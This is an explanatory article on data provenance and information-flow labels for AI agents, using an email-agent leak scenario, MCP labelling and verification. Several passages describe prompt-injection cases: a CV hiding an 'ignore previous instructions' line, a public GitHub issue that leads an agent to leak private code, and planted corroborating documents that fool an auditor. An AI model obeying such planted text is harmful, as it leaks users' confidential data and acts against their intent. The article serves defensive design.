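# Data provenance in AI agent systems: verified information and the leakage of sensitive context

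## Agents, retrieved data and provenance

Data provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, what has happened to it since and who handled it. RAND's *Data Provenance* uses IBM's definition, "the historical record of data that details data's origins", and adds that any system built on unverified or manipulated data risks producing harmful output.

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools it can call, such as search, email or file access. Provenance is especially urgent for agents because they read material from many people and places, act on it, and pass some of it on. If each item carries a record of its origin, ordinary software around the model can block actions based on material from unknown sources and stop restricted material from reaching the wrong reader. Without that record, much of the protection depends on the model's own judgement and on a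 person approving its actions. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article on building such records into the company's agent products, argues that human approval scales poorly, makes reviewers less attentive, and removes the autonomy that made the agent useful.

The same article gives an example of how an agent could leak confidential information. Alex asks his agent to deal with the unanswered email in his inbox. One message, from Priya, contains a preview of the confidential quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who asks about sales but isn't allowed to see the figures ahead of time. Unless something prevents it, the agent may well answer Marco's question with Priya's figures. The example involves no attack, since both emails are genuine and Alex is allowed to read them.

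### One turn of the loop

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) as input and produces another as output. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines the context as the input sequence for one such run. Every model has a hard limit on the length of its context. The model can draw only on this context and on what training left in its weights. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists what an agent's context may contain besides the user's request: general instructions, the state of the environment, the results of earlier actions, information from long-term memory, and the available tools.

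*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in which an agent runs. The surrounding program sends the model the conversation so far and descriptions of the tools. The model produces either an answer in plain language or a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The model cannot carry out the request itself, for example by opening a mailbox. The program reads the request, decides whether to carry it out, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model produces a final answer.

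Suppose Alex types "answer my unread email". The program puts the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, before his request. It also adds a note from the agent's long-term memory, recorded in an earlier session, that Alex likes replies to contain exact figures. The model requests the unread mail, and the mail tool returns the messages from Priya and Marco. The model then requests the company's advice on internal correspondence, and a search tool returns a wiki page that any employee can edit. The note and the wiki page are additions to Microsoft's scene. For the next call to the model, the program turns the whole conversation into a single string.

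| Material in the context | Who wrote it | Who may read it | Role marker on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Alex | Alex | user |
| The recalled note | The agent, from a source nobody recorded | Nobody recorded this | varies with the program |
| Priya's email | Priya | Alex and Priya | tool |
| Marco's email | Marco | Alex and Marco | tool |
| The wiki page | Any employee | Every employee | tool |

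Of the last three columns, only the role marker is part of the format in which the model receives the text, and three documents by different authors share the same marker. Priya's message will probably contain a "From" line, but that line is ordinary text, and the author of any other document could type an identical one.

*OpenAI Harmony Response Format* (OpenAI, 2025), a guide for developers who run OpenAI's gpt-oss models, shows a complete sequence of this kind. It starts with the system text, followed by the developer's instructions with a list of weather tools, a user's question about the weather in San Francisco, the model's reasoning, its tool call, and the tool's result (sunny, 20 degrees). Special tokens mark the start and end of each message. A header gives the role or the tool's name, a channel that separates internal reasoning from text meant for the user, and sometimes a recipient.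 The header has no field for who wrote the data the tool fetched or who may read it. Other models use different markers, but Hugging Face's *Chat templates* notes that a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens".

The role markers do have some effect. OpenAI's guide ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict, with system text at the top and tool output at the bottom. But the model has to apply that ranking, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking more from how a passage sounds than from its marker.

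The string also gets longer as the task goes on. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes how coding assistants reassemble the full context on every call, including results that will never be referred to again, because the service that runs the model keeps no state between calls. So Priya's figures, which the agent read at the start, are still in the model's context when it writes to Marco, unless the program has removed them.

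### Acting on unverified material

Integrity is how far one can trust that no untrusted party wrote or altered a piece of data. Data of high integrity can still be wrong, as when Priya mistypes a number in a genuine email. In Alex's context, the wiki page has low integrity because anyone in the company could have changed it that morning. The integrity of the recalled note is unknown, because it may come from something Alex said or from a line in an email that the agent once summarised. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, cites studies in which text from untrusted web pages and documents entered an agent's memory, stayed there unnoticed and later steered its behaviour.

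In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads, in order to change what the agent does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The attack works if the model follows that line as an instruction instead of treating it as part of the CV.

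SQL injection is a similar weakness in older software. An attacker types database commands into an input, such as the name field of a web form, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the value separately from the command, so that the database never treats the value as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions from the proper source, or mark which passages are data. He expects such measures to make attacks harder, but doubts that they will ever eliminate the vulnerability. He recommends using deterministic safeguards outside the model to limit what the system can do, and giving up the use case if the remaining risk is intolerable.

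Retrieved data can cause harm even without a hidden command. If a wiki page lists an outdated address for the finance team and the agent sends a document there, the agent has acted on unverified information. A detector of malicious instructions would not have flagged the page.

### Passing material to the wrong reader

Confidentiality concerns who may see a piece of data. A leak occurs when information reaches a recipient who had no permission to have it, which can happen without an attacker, as Marco's case shows. Permission is the simplest test; under the theory of contextual integrity, the test is whether a flow of information fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Costa and colleagues write that models misread their users' intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy, and that the consequences can resemble those of an attack.

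Integrity and confidentiality vary independently. In Costa and colleagues' examples, a search of a corporate database returns text that is trusted and confidential, while a search of the public web returns text that is untrusted and public. They add that outsiders may be able to see the effects of a web search, for instance in a site's visitor statistics. A tool that seems only to read data can therefore also send it. If the model puts one of Priya's figures into a web search query, the query carries that figure outside the company.

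The worst cases combine a failure of integrity with a failure of confidentiality. Microsoft describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants with access to GitHub, the code-hosting site. A stranger who has no access to a company's private repository opens an issue, a public request for a fix, in the company's public repository. The issue asks for information from the private repository to be posted as a public comment. An employee's agent, which has the employee's access to both repositories, picks up the issue, reads the private repository and posts the contents in public.

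### Tools, other agents and boundaries

How much material mixes in one context depends on how easily an agent can reach new sources, and reaching them has become very easy. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard by which agents find and call tools on servers. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) explains that it was created because every new data source needed its own custom connection. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, report more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's software libraries in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from just over 90 million in November 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted the protocol since December 2025, and the current specification dates from July 2026.

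Users routinely combine tools from several servers, which makes risk "a property of the session, not of any single server" (Model Context Protocol Blog, March 2026). For example, a mail server that only reads an inbox cannot send the confidential figures in it anywhere, and a web tool alone has no access to them, but an agent using both in one session could send the figures to an outside site. An agent also cannot rely on a server to identify itself accurately. The reference pages for the Model Context Protocol in Python describe the identity that a server attaches to its results as "self-reported and unverified", and restrict its use to display, logging and debugging.

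An agent can also get data from other agents. In a multi-agent system, agents exchange messages or observe one another's output, and in some systems they also share memory. Suppose Marco also has an agent, and it asks Alex's agent for anything relevant to the sales forecast. Alex's agent replies with a two-sentence summary. One of the sentences came from Priya's email, but the message does not show this. The message also crosses a boundary, a line across which permission to see data changes. Boundaries separate users, organisations and sessions as well as agents, so a note in an agent's memory can cross one without anyone sending a message. This happens when the agent saves the note while working for one person and recalls it while working for another.

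### Logs, access lists and filters

Most organisations already keep logs, restrict access to files and scan outgoing text. Each of these measures misses something in Alex's case, which is a reason to consider adding provenance.

A log might show that the agent opened Priya's email, opened Marco's, and then sent Marco a reply. Those entries are consistent with a leak, but also with a polite reply that reveals nothing. Wang and colleagues use a similar case, in which a log shows that an agent retrieved a web page and later called an email tool, but not whether the recipient and body came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. If the log keeps the full text, an auditor can read the reply and recognise the numbers, but only after Marco has received them. According to the survey, more detailed logging would not solve the problem either. An auditor has to infer whether a tool call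 depended on a particular input, for example by replaying the run without that input or by tracking information during the run. Provenance consists of these links between items, and a log provides some of the evidence for them.

An access control list specifies who may open a file. Alex is on the list for both emails, and his agent acts for him, so both requests succeed. The list controls who can open Priya's email, but the problem comes from a sentence the agent writes ten steps later, which the list doesn't control. The list is still useful because it records who may open her email, and that information should travel with her figures. Wang and colleagues treat access control and provenance as complementary. Permissions determine which tools an agent can use, and provenance helps determine whether a particular call should go ahead. For example, a search tool may be allowed to take in untrusted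 web pages, while an email tool accepts only arguments derived from what the user authorised.

Content filters screen text by its wording. One might block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but David C warns that an attacker can rephrase it in endless ways. Confidential material that looks ordinary is even harder to filter. A sentence saying that sales rose by four per cent reads the same whether the number comes from a press release or from Priya's preview, and whether Marco may have it depends only on that origin. Integrity can't be judged from wording alone either. Wang and colleagues observe that a web page can be safe to summarise but become unsafe once an instruction embedded in it determines the recipient of an email.

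### Two older traditions

Provenance in agents draws on two fields much older than language models. The first, data lineage, produced standards such as W3C PROV for describing how people and processes turn one item into another, mostly so that somebody can later reconstruct what happened. The second is information flow control in secure computing, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces to work by Denning in 1976 and by Sabelfeld and Myers in 2003. Its aim is to decide whether a program may take an action before the program takes it. Each piece of data carries a short machine-readable label, most often for its confidentiality and integrity, for as long as the system holds it. Agents need something from both fields, but they add objects that neither had to describe, such as generated claims, recalled memories and messages between agents. They also make data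 harder to trace. Software can follow a value that a conventional program copies from one variable to another, but a language model computes its output over the entire context. Any sentence that Alex's agent writes to Marco might therefore be influenced by Priya's email, and a reader cannot always tell from the sentence whether it was.

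## How provenance is attached to retrieved data

The program that runs an agent can easily record where data comes from, because it carries out every retrieval itself. When Alex's agent requests his unread mail, the program can log which tool it called, the query and the time. The mail server stores the sender and recipients of each message. Most of this information disappears when the program turns the result into text for the model. To keep it, the program has to store a separate record alongside the text, in a form that ordinary code can read and the model can't change.

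### A record for one paragraph

Take the paragraph in Priya's email that contains the quarterly sales figures. A full record for it might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Company mail server, message 4182, second paragraph | The mail server |
| Author | Priya | The mail server, if it authenticated her |
| Version or hash | A hash of the paragraph's exact text | The program |
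| Time of retrieval | 3 December 2026, 09:14 | The program |
| Tool and query | The mail tool, with the query "unread" | The program |
| Permitted readers | Alex and Priya | The mail server, from the sender and recipient fields |
| Derived from | The finance team's sales workbook | Priya |

A hash is a short string computed from a text. Changing a single digit in the text changes the hash, so a program can check later that it still has the text it retrieved. RAND relays advice to use hashes for this check and digital signatures to establish who a document came from. The hash and the retrieval time matter even more for the editable wiki page in Alex's context, because its text can change within hours while its address stays the same.

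The last row is the hardest to fill in. The mail server cannot detect that Priya copied her figures from a workbook, so unless she links to the file, the record begins with her email. If the finance team later corrects the workbook, nothing in the record connects the correction to the paragraph.

### The W3C PROV model

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a general model for records like this one. PROV has three basic classes. An entity is a piece of data or some other thing, an activity is a process that uses or produces entities, and an agent is whoever is responsible for them. An agent can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so Priya and Alex's AI agent both count as agents.

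In PROV, the call to the mail tool is an activity. It used one entity, the query, and generated another, the tool's result. The record associates the call with Alex's agent, attributes the email to Priya, and marks the paragraph as derived from the email. It attaches the time to the call, and the hash and permitted readers to the paragraph as attributes. PROV allows extra attributes but defines no standard attribute for permitted readers or trustworthiness, so two organisations that both use PROV may record them differently.

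PROV also has no specific classes for calls to a language model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, each tool execution and each model call as an activity, and each prompt and response as an entity. A developer adds one line above the code of each tool so that the software saves the tool's inputs and outputs every time the tool runs. A wrapper around the language model saves the prompt, the response, and details such as the model's name and settings. If a tool relied on a model's answer, the software links the tool execution to the model call.

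Souza and colleagues apply this to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer as the machine prints it. A physics simulation explores options for the next layer, an analysis routine scores them, and an agent uses a language model to choose one. Each choice affects the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so one bad decision may spoil every layer above it. An engineer who finds a flaw can follow the links from the decision back through the model's response and prompt to the sensor data. The evaluation demonstrates such queries but is preliminary, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

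### From the passage to the reply

A record of prompts and responses still does not show what the model did with Priya's paragraph. Wang and colleagues argue that agents need nine kinds of link between items and steps. PROV has three of them: a step used an item, a step generated an item, and one item derives from another. It has weaker versions of four more. The other two, support and contradiction, have no counterpart in PROV because they require someone to compare what two texts say.

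Alex's reply to Marco illustrates the differences. The program gave the model Priya's email, Marco's email and the wiki page, so in PROV's terms the model call used all three. Wang and colleagues add a stronger link, dependence, which holds only if the step would have gone differently without the item. The reply may depend on just one of the three. Suppose the reply gives the rise in sales as 14 per cent, but Priya wrote 4 per cent. That sentence derives from her email even though the email doesn't support it. If Priya later sends a correction, the agent should stop relying on her first email, but that email still exists. In PROV, an invalidated entity no longer exists, so the survey redefines invalidation as marking an item unusable while keeping it on record.

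These links are not equally trustworthy, because they enter the record in different ways. The program can emit a link at run time, which reliably shows that Priya's email was in the context because the program assembled that context. An investigator can infer a link afterwards, for instance by replaying the step without her email. Support also has to be inferred, since a person or another model must judge whether the email justifies the sentence. The model can also declare a link itself by writing "according to Priya's email".

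The survey rates declared links as the weakest. A model can cite a passage that it didn't use, or act on a recalled memory that it never mentions. Even when the cited passage exists and concerns the right subject, it may not support the claim, a failure that researchers have measured in several settings. The model's written reasoning has the same weakness, because it is also generated text, not an observation of the computation behind the reply. An attacker could also hide an instruction in a web page telling the model to attribute a false figure to the finance department, and the citation would make the figure more credible.

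Links recorded at run time are reliable, but they overstate influence because they include everything in the context, whether or not it affected the reply. Inferred links are more precise but slow to obtain. Testing for dependence takes one replay per candidate link, and models can give different answers to the same input, so a changed reply may be due to chance. A policy check that decides whether an email may be sent can't wait for these replays, so it has to treat everything the program supplied as a possible influence. As a result, labels tend to be stricter than necessary.

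Wang and colleagues advise organisations that want auditable agents to log each step and spend the remaining money on the ability to replay runs and on agreed rules for judging when evidence supports a claim. More detailed logs would not establish whether a claim depended on the evidence or was supported by it.

### Where labels come from

The full provenance record is too long for a policy check to interpret each time an agent acts, so the check uses a much shorter label, which software derives from the record by a fixed rule.

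Files are the simplest case, because the list of people who may open a file can serve as its reader set. For an email, the readers are the sender and the recipients. The author is less certain, because the "From" line can be forged. Mail servers can check a cryptographic signature that the sending domain attaches to a message. A valid signature establishes that Priya's company sent the message, but someone else may have been using her account.

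GitHub's labels are based primarily on a repository's visibility. Files from a public repository are labeled "public" and "untrusted", since outsiders can propose changes to them, while files from a private repository are labeled "private" and "trusted", since only collaborators can change them. Microsoft, which worked with GitHub on the labels, describes issues in private repositories as trusted too. But *ifc* (2026), the software package that defines the labels, treats issues as untrusted everywhere in its version of 18 May, on the grounds that attackers can control their contents. The stricter rule makes sense if, for example, an employee pastes a customer's bug report into a private issue. Visibility shows who could post the text, but whoever writes the rule must still decide whether that makes the text trustworthy.

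A rule can also depend on who wrote each item. GitHub (2025) introduced a "Lockdown mode" for its MCP server that restricts content from untrusted contributors in public repositories. This mode distinguishes a maintainer's comment from a stranger's on the same page, which a label for the whole repository can't do.

GitHub's labels mark private data only as "private", without listing who can read it. When data is about to leave, the client looks up who has access to the repository. The decision therefore reflects permissions at the time of sending, which may have changed since the agent read the file. If a search covers several repositories and any match is private, the whole result is labeled private. An empty result is labeled public because it contains no repository data. That seems slightly too lenient, since learning that a company's private code never mentions a certain customer could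 be informative.

If nobody has written a rule for labeling a tool's results, the tool's description may help. MCP servers can attach four hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it interacts with an "open world" of outside entities. Microsoft suggests deriving cautious labels from such descriptions. Software would label results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. It would also assume that a tool's result might include anything from its arguments.

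The hints come from the server, which the client may not trust. According to the Model Context Protocol Blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a hint it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore all hints from untrusted servers. Under the specification's compromise, clients treat hints as untrusted unless they trust the server, and decide how much weight to give them. A tool without hints counts as destructive and open-world. When labelling data, a client risks little by believing an unknown server that describes its tool as open-world, because this only makes the label stricter. But if the client believes such a server's claim that a tool is not open-world, it could label text written by an attacker as trusted.

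Even a hint set in good faith can be ambiguous. "Open world" may mean everything beyond the local machine on one server and everything beyond the company network on another. The blog says the safest course is to treat whatever counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

### Carrying labels in MCP

A label has to be sent with the data it describes. Microsoft's scheme puts it in `_meta`, a field that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides for additional information about requests and results. MCP's draft schema lets developers begin the names of their own entries with a prefix, similar to a web domain, so that entries from different developers don't clash. Microsoft and GitHub use the name `com.github.ifc/labels`.

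The entry can contain several labels, each with a path that identifies the part of the message it applies to. The path `$` stands for the whole message. In Microsoft's example, an agent is about to post an announcement to a channel in Teams, the company's chat application:

| Part of the request | Its own label | Label that applies |
|---|---|---|
| The whole request | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
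| Team, channel and content type | None | Untrusted, public |
| Text of the announcement | Trusted, readable by two named users | Trusted, readable by two named users |

The team, the channel and the content type inherit their label from the request that contains them, but the announcement has its own. Labels can also pass upwards. If a mail tool labels each message in Alex's inbox but not the list, the list takes its label from the messages. Servers therefore need to label only the parts that differ.

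This precision is useful when one result mixes material from several people. A single label for Alex's inbox would have to be strict enough for Priya's figures, so it would also restrict every newsletter. With a label on each message, the program could in principle give the model the newsletters and withhold the figures.

Most labelling is coarser than the format allows. GitHub's server attaches one label to each whole result, and only if the client requests the feature. GitHub's command-line coding assistant, Copilot CLI, has experimental support for labels. It keeps a single label for its entire context, updates it after each result, and attaches it to each new tool call. Microsoft notes that this support doesn't yet cover all of GitHub's tools or work with other MCP servers.

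Most servers don't produce labels. For these, Microsoft has released a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the servers and adds labels to the results. Someone has to prepare it for each tool by describing the structure of the tool's output, writing a short function that works out the result's labels, and choosing or writing a policy. Microsoft has done this for selected tools in its own workplace products. A mail result includes the sender and recipients, so the function can use their addresses as a reader set. But if a wiki tool returns only the text of a page, the function can't determine who edited it, so it has to treat the text as untrusted or look up the page's edit history.

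### Labelling tools instead of data

Preparing every tool in this way takes a lot of work. In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, Ntousakis (2026) argues that labelling individual pieces of data is too hard at scale, and presents SAMOS, which labels tools instead. The developer or administrator marks each tool "high" or "low" twice, once for the confidentiality of what it reads and once for where it writes. For example, a tool that reads private repositories has a high read mark, and a tool that posts to a public page has a low write mark. Optional annotations list what else the tool needs, such as particular network addresses, folders or programs.

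In SAMOS, as in Microsoft's scheme, a gateway handles all tool calls. Each session starts at low confidentiality unless the user specifies otherwise, and the gateway updates the level after every call. SAMOS requires no change to the model or to how the agent plans. Its two marks per tool are also far easier to write than a function that interprets each result.

Many tools handle both kinds of data. GitHub's tool for reading files, for example, works on public and private repositories, so neither mark is right for all its results. Ntousakis offers two solutions. The tool could report the confidentiality of each result, which amounts to labelling the data instead of the tool. Or the developer could split it into one tool for public files and another for private ones, but the agent would then have to choose the correct one.

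Alex's inbox is a harder case because two levels can't express that Priya may see the figures and Marco may not. A mail-reading tool would get a high mark because some messages are confidential. If the tool for sending mail has a low mark, a rule against moving data from high to low would block the leak to Marco, but also a reply to Priya that quotes her own figures. If the sending tool has a high mark, the rule would allow both emails. Ntousakis acknowledges that a binary scheme may be too crude for complex cases and that manual annotation may be inconsistent. The system also assumes that the tools behave correctly. The thesis tests the system only on the GitHub attack, which doesn't show how often the system would interfere with ordinary work.

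Tool labels work best when a tool handles only one kind of data, such as a public weather service or a payroll database. They are also a reasonable default for tools that nobody has studied closely. Shared inboxes, document stores and code hosts need labels on the data instead.

### The state of the standards

An organisation that runs both the client and the server can put whatever it likes in `_meta`. But according to the Model Context Protocol Blog, off-the-shelf clients don't read entries they weren't built to recognise. For labels to work between arbitrary clients and servers, the protocol has to define them.

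By late 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had not added annotations for trust and sensitivity. The main proposal to add them, SEP-1913, comes from engineers at GitHub and OpenAI. MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which sets out the work of a group that studies such proposals, still listed it as a draft on 20 April 2026. In spring 2026, kapil8811 submitted a trial library for the proposal in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. The library lets servers declare where data comes from or goes to and what kind it is, such as medical data, financial data or credentials. It then passes these annotations along a chain of tools. Microsoft also intends to work with the MCP community on a proposal for labels and policies.

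In late November, Model Context Protocol's page for the group still listed as open the question of whether tool responses should carry annotations at all. The question matters because a server describes its tools before it fetches anything, so those descriptions can't indicate whether the next email will be a newsletter or a sales preview.

The fields that MCP does define don't record who wrote the data or who may read it. Model Context Protocol (2025) lists three standard annotations for content, which give its audience, its priority and when it was last modified. The audience values are roles in the conversation, either user or assistant, and don't identify people. Model Context Protocol also standardizes the names of the `_meta` entries for tracing, so an investigator can match up different programs' logs of the same request and find out which calls belonged together.

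### Who vouches for the record

Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance for provenance records. At the lowest, the program writes its records to an ordinary log, which the operator can edit, shorten or reorder, so the reader has to trust the operator. At the middle level, a tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. One common method is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it. If someone deletes the record of retrieving Priya's email, the hash in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. The operator could hide the deletion by recomputing all the later hashes, unless an outsider holds a copy of the latest one. At the highest level, the records are attested, which means that a party or device the reader trusts has signed a statement about them, and the reader doesn't have to trust the operator.

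None of the agent systems in the survey reports having more than an ordinary log. This is adequate for debugging, where the people who read the log also produced it, but not for an audit. If a regulator asked whether Alex's agent had passed on the sales figures, the evidence would be a file that Alex's company could have altered.

A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check that the holder of the matching private key signed exactly this text. If the mail server signs Priya's message together with its label, Alex's program can detect a change to either in transit. The signature doesn't show that the sales figures are correct, that the server chose the right readers, or that the agent used the message. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about whole records: attestation can establish that nobody has altered the links since the program recorded them, but an inferred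 link may have been wrong from the start.

Language models also complicate provenance because they rarely pass text on unchanged. When Alex's agent condenses Priya's email into one sentence, the server's signature on the email doesn't cover that sentence. The program can sign the sentence itself, but a reader then has to trust that the program reports the sentence's source correctly.

Some designs would build message signing into MCP. An individual's draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposes signed messages with five levels of trust, from no verification to full authentication of both sides with a check for withdrawn credentials. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification separate from the labelling gateway, includes message signing and an audit function. Such measures make it harder to impersonate a server, but an authenticated server can still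 attach the wrong label.

### Labels that cross organisations

A label's effect depends on who controls the software that receives it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. With each step, more of the necessary controls are beyond the reach of the organisation that deploys an agent.

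Within one company, administrators can require every program to pass provenance labels on, and can reject results that arrive without them. Partner companies can impose the same duty by contract, but each has to rely on the others to fulfil it. On the open internet, there is no reason to expect an unfamiliar agent to read the labels at all.

Suppose Alex's agent sends the sales figures to an outside accountant's agent, with a label that restricts them to Alex, Priya and the accountant. The accountant's software doesn't recognise the label and discards it, and the accountant's agent later includes the figures in a summary for a subcontractor. Nobody acted in bad faith, and Alex's company can't detect the leak. The company could enforce the restriction only before the message left, so its check at that point has to cover whether the company trusts the accountant's systems as well as the accountant.

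A missing integrity label is easier to deal with, because the receiver bears the risk and can treat anything unlabelled as untrusted. A forged label is more dangerous, since an outside agent could send a false invoice labelled as trusted. The receiving program should therefore determine the integrity of incoming data from facts it can check, such as the authenticated identity of the sender, and treat the attached label only as a claim. Microsoft's scheme offers firm guarantees provided attackers can't manipulate the labels, which a company can largely ensure on its own servers but not on servers run by outsiders.

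Protocols for communication between agents don't solve this problem either. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, launched with a free-form metadata field but no standard label for trust or permitted readers. Two organisations can agree to put labels there, but agents outside the agreement would ignore them. Reid and colleagues also list standards for agent identity among the gaps in the infrastructure that controls depend on. A receiver that can't reliably identify the sender has little basis for deciding how far to trust a message.

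### Secrets in the record

Provenance records can reveal the information they help protect. A search query may contain the name of a company that Alex's employer hopes to buy. A reader set that includes a law firm known for takeovers could reveal almost as much. In Microsoft's Teams example, the label contains the user IDs of the people who may read the announcement, and the server receives those IDs along with the text.

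More precise labels disclose more information. GitHub's gateway for automated workflows used to mark confidential data with a general "secret" tag, but its labels now contain the repository's owner and name. Policies can therefore distinguish one private repository from another, but anyone who sees the label also learns the repository's name. GitHub's MCP server avoids this by labeling results only as "private", which requires a lookup whenever data is about to leave.

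A hash can leak information if the text is short and predictable. Someone who has the hash of "Sales rose by 4 per cent" can hash the same sentence with different percentages until one matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this.

Wang and colleagues warn that full records of an agent's work may contain passwords, confidential documents and personal data. They recommend collecting less, encrypting what remains, and limiting who can see it and how long it is kept. These precautions can get in an auditor's way, since the auditor may want to examine the very material that was removed. One compromise they raise is to sign only the record's structure, meaning its items, their links and their order. An auditor could then detect a missing step without reading Priya's email. But if the items are identifiable, the structure alone would show that the agent opened her message shortly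 before it wrote to Marco.

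## What it takes for information to count as verified

Suppose the mail server has signed Priya's email and the program has stored a hash of the paragraph with her sales figures. Software could then mark that paragraph "verified", and Alex might conclude that sales rose by 4 per cent, although nobody has checked the number. "Verified" can refer to at least five properties, and the signature and hash concern only two of them.

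| Property | What it takes to establish it | Can the provenance record do this alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The source is who it claims to be | An authenticated account or signing key | Yes, as far as the account or key |
| The content is unaltered | A hash or signature made at the source | Yes |
| The source is reliable on this matter | A judgement about expertise and past accuracy | No, though it can supply the history |
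| The content is still current | A version history, and knowledge of what has changed since | Partly |
| The content supports the claim | A comparison of the two texts | No |

Practical advice often mixes these properties. RAND's guide relays suggestions to check hashes and signatures, validate data through several sources, and score trustworthiness by citation count, institutional affiliation and topical match. But a forged document can list a prestigious affiliation, and a valid signature doesn't rule out that a document is years out of date.

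A source's reliability depends on the subject. Priya is a good source on sales and perhaps a poor one on travel rules, so a single trust score for her would be wrong for one or the other. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates whether a source exists and supports the claim from whether it is adequate for the user's situation. Adequacy depends on things like the study's design, date and population, so a sound trial in adults may be the wrong basis for a child's dose.

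### Genuine messages with false contents

If a thief steals Priya's password and emails Alex to say that a supplier's bank details have changed, the server signs the message because it came from her account, and the hash matches. If Priya usually handles payments, even judging the message by her reliability would favour it. A phone call to her would probably expose the fraud, unless the thief also controls her phone. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), a study of defences against planted documents, allows for attackers who have compromised a source but leaves out of scope "the veracity of a fluent falsehood with legitimate provenance".

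A signed page can also be wrong with no attacker involved. If the finance team types 14 per cent instead of 4 in results it publishes and signs, the signature only makes the error more convincing. Somebody has to compare the page with another source to catch the mistake. A good provenance record helps indirectly by pointing to the workbook from which the team copied the figure.

A superseded document passes the same checks. The company's 2025 travel policy may stay on the server, authentic and unaltered, long after the 2026 policy replaces it. Wang and colleagues record such a replacement as an update link, but only if both versions share the same identified location, such as a file address or memory key; similar wording isn't enough. If the department publishes the new policy at a new address, the program may never link it to the old one.

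A later document doesn't automatically overrule an earlier one. Wang and colleagues set three conditions for marking an item unusable: the new item must contradict the old one or remove something it presupposed, be more recent, and be at least as authoritative. If a colleague's chat message contradicts the travel policy, the program should record the contradiction and leave the decision to someone else. Two figures for different dates may not conflict, since a bank balance can be zero on Monday and positive on Friday.

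### Two agents that cite each other

On Monday, Alex's agent reads in a newsletter that a competitor will close an office, and records the claim in a note on the company wiki. Marco's agent reads the note and repeats the claim in a briefing, citing the note. On Wednesday, Alex's agent looks for confirmation, finds the briefing, and adds it to the note as a second source. Anyone who counts citations will think that two sources agree, but the briefing's claim also came from the newsletter.

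To test this, a program can follow the derivation links backwards. Wednesday's note derives from Monday's note and the briefing, the briefing derives from Monday's note, and Monday's note derives from the newsletter. All the links lead back to the newsletter, so there is only one source. The trace works only if the record keeps the two versions of the note separate. In Wang and colleagues' definition, a derived item must be later than its source, so links between dated versions can't form a circle.

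Two sources aren't independent if they trace back to the same original source. They may not be independent even if they appear to have separate origins, because two newsletters, for example, may have copied the same press release without saying so.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, tested a system that looks for agreement between documents without tracing them to their roots. One agent reads the retrieved documents and turns them into short structured claims. An auditor scores each claim, and the agent that writes the answer sees only the claims that pass. The auditor's formula is

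R = I × (1 − S)

where I measures how much the answer changes if the claim is removed, and S is the share of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with it. The auditor rejects any claim with a risk R above 0.65. A false claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support scores 0.9 and fails. If an attacker plants enough documents for half of the other claims to agree, the score falls to 0.45 and the claim passes. When Yu and colleagues planted false documents that corroborated one another, 70.3 per cent of these attacks got past the audit.

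Computing S from distinct roots would block some of these attacks, such as those in which one account uploaded all the documents, but it wouldn't stop an attacker with several unconnected accounts.

### Support, derivation and influence

By the time Alex asks how the quarter went, the company has published its results. His agent answers that sales rose by 4 per cent. Three items in its context have different relations to that sentence:

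| Item | Supports the sentence? | Did the sentence derive from it? | Did it influence the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A press report with the same figure, which the agent didn't use | Yes | No | No |
| A remembered note that Alex likes exact figures | No | No | Yes |

Wang and colleagues give a separate test for each relation. A source supports a claim if a third party who reads only the two, and takes the source as true, judges that it gives enough reason to accept the claim. Evaluators have to agree in advance on how much reason is enough, or they will reach different answers. It doesn't matter whether the agent ever read the source. A claim is derived from a source if its content is a transformation of the source's content, such as a copy, an extract, a summary or a translation. Influence covers dependence, which can be tested with a replay that leaves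 out the item, and also whether the step would have happened at all.

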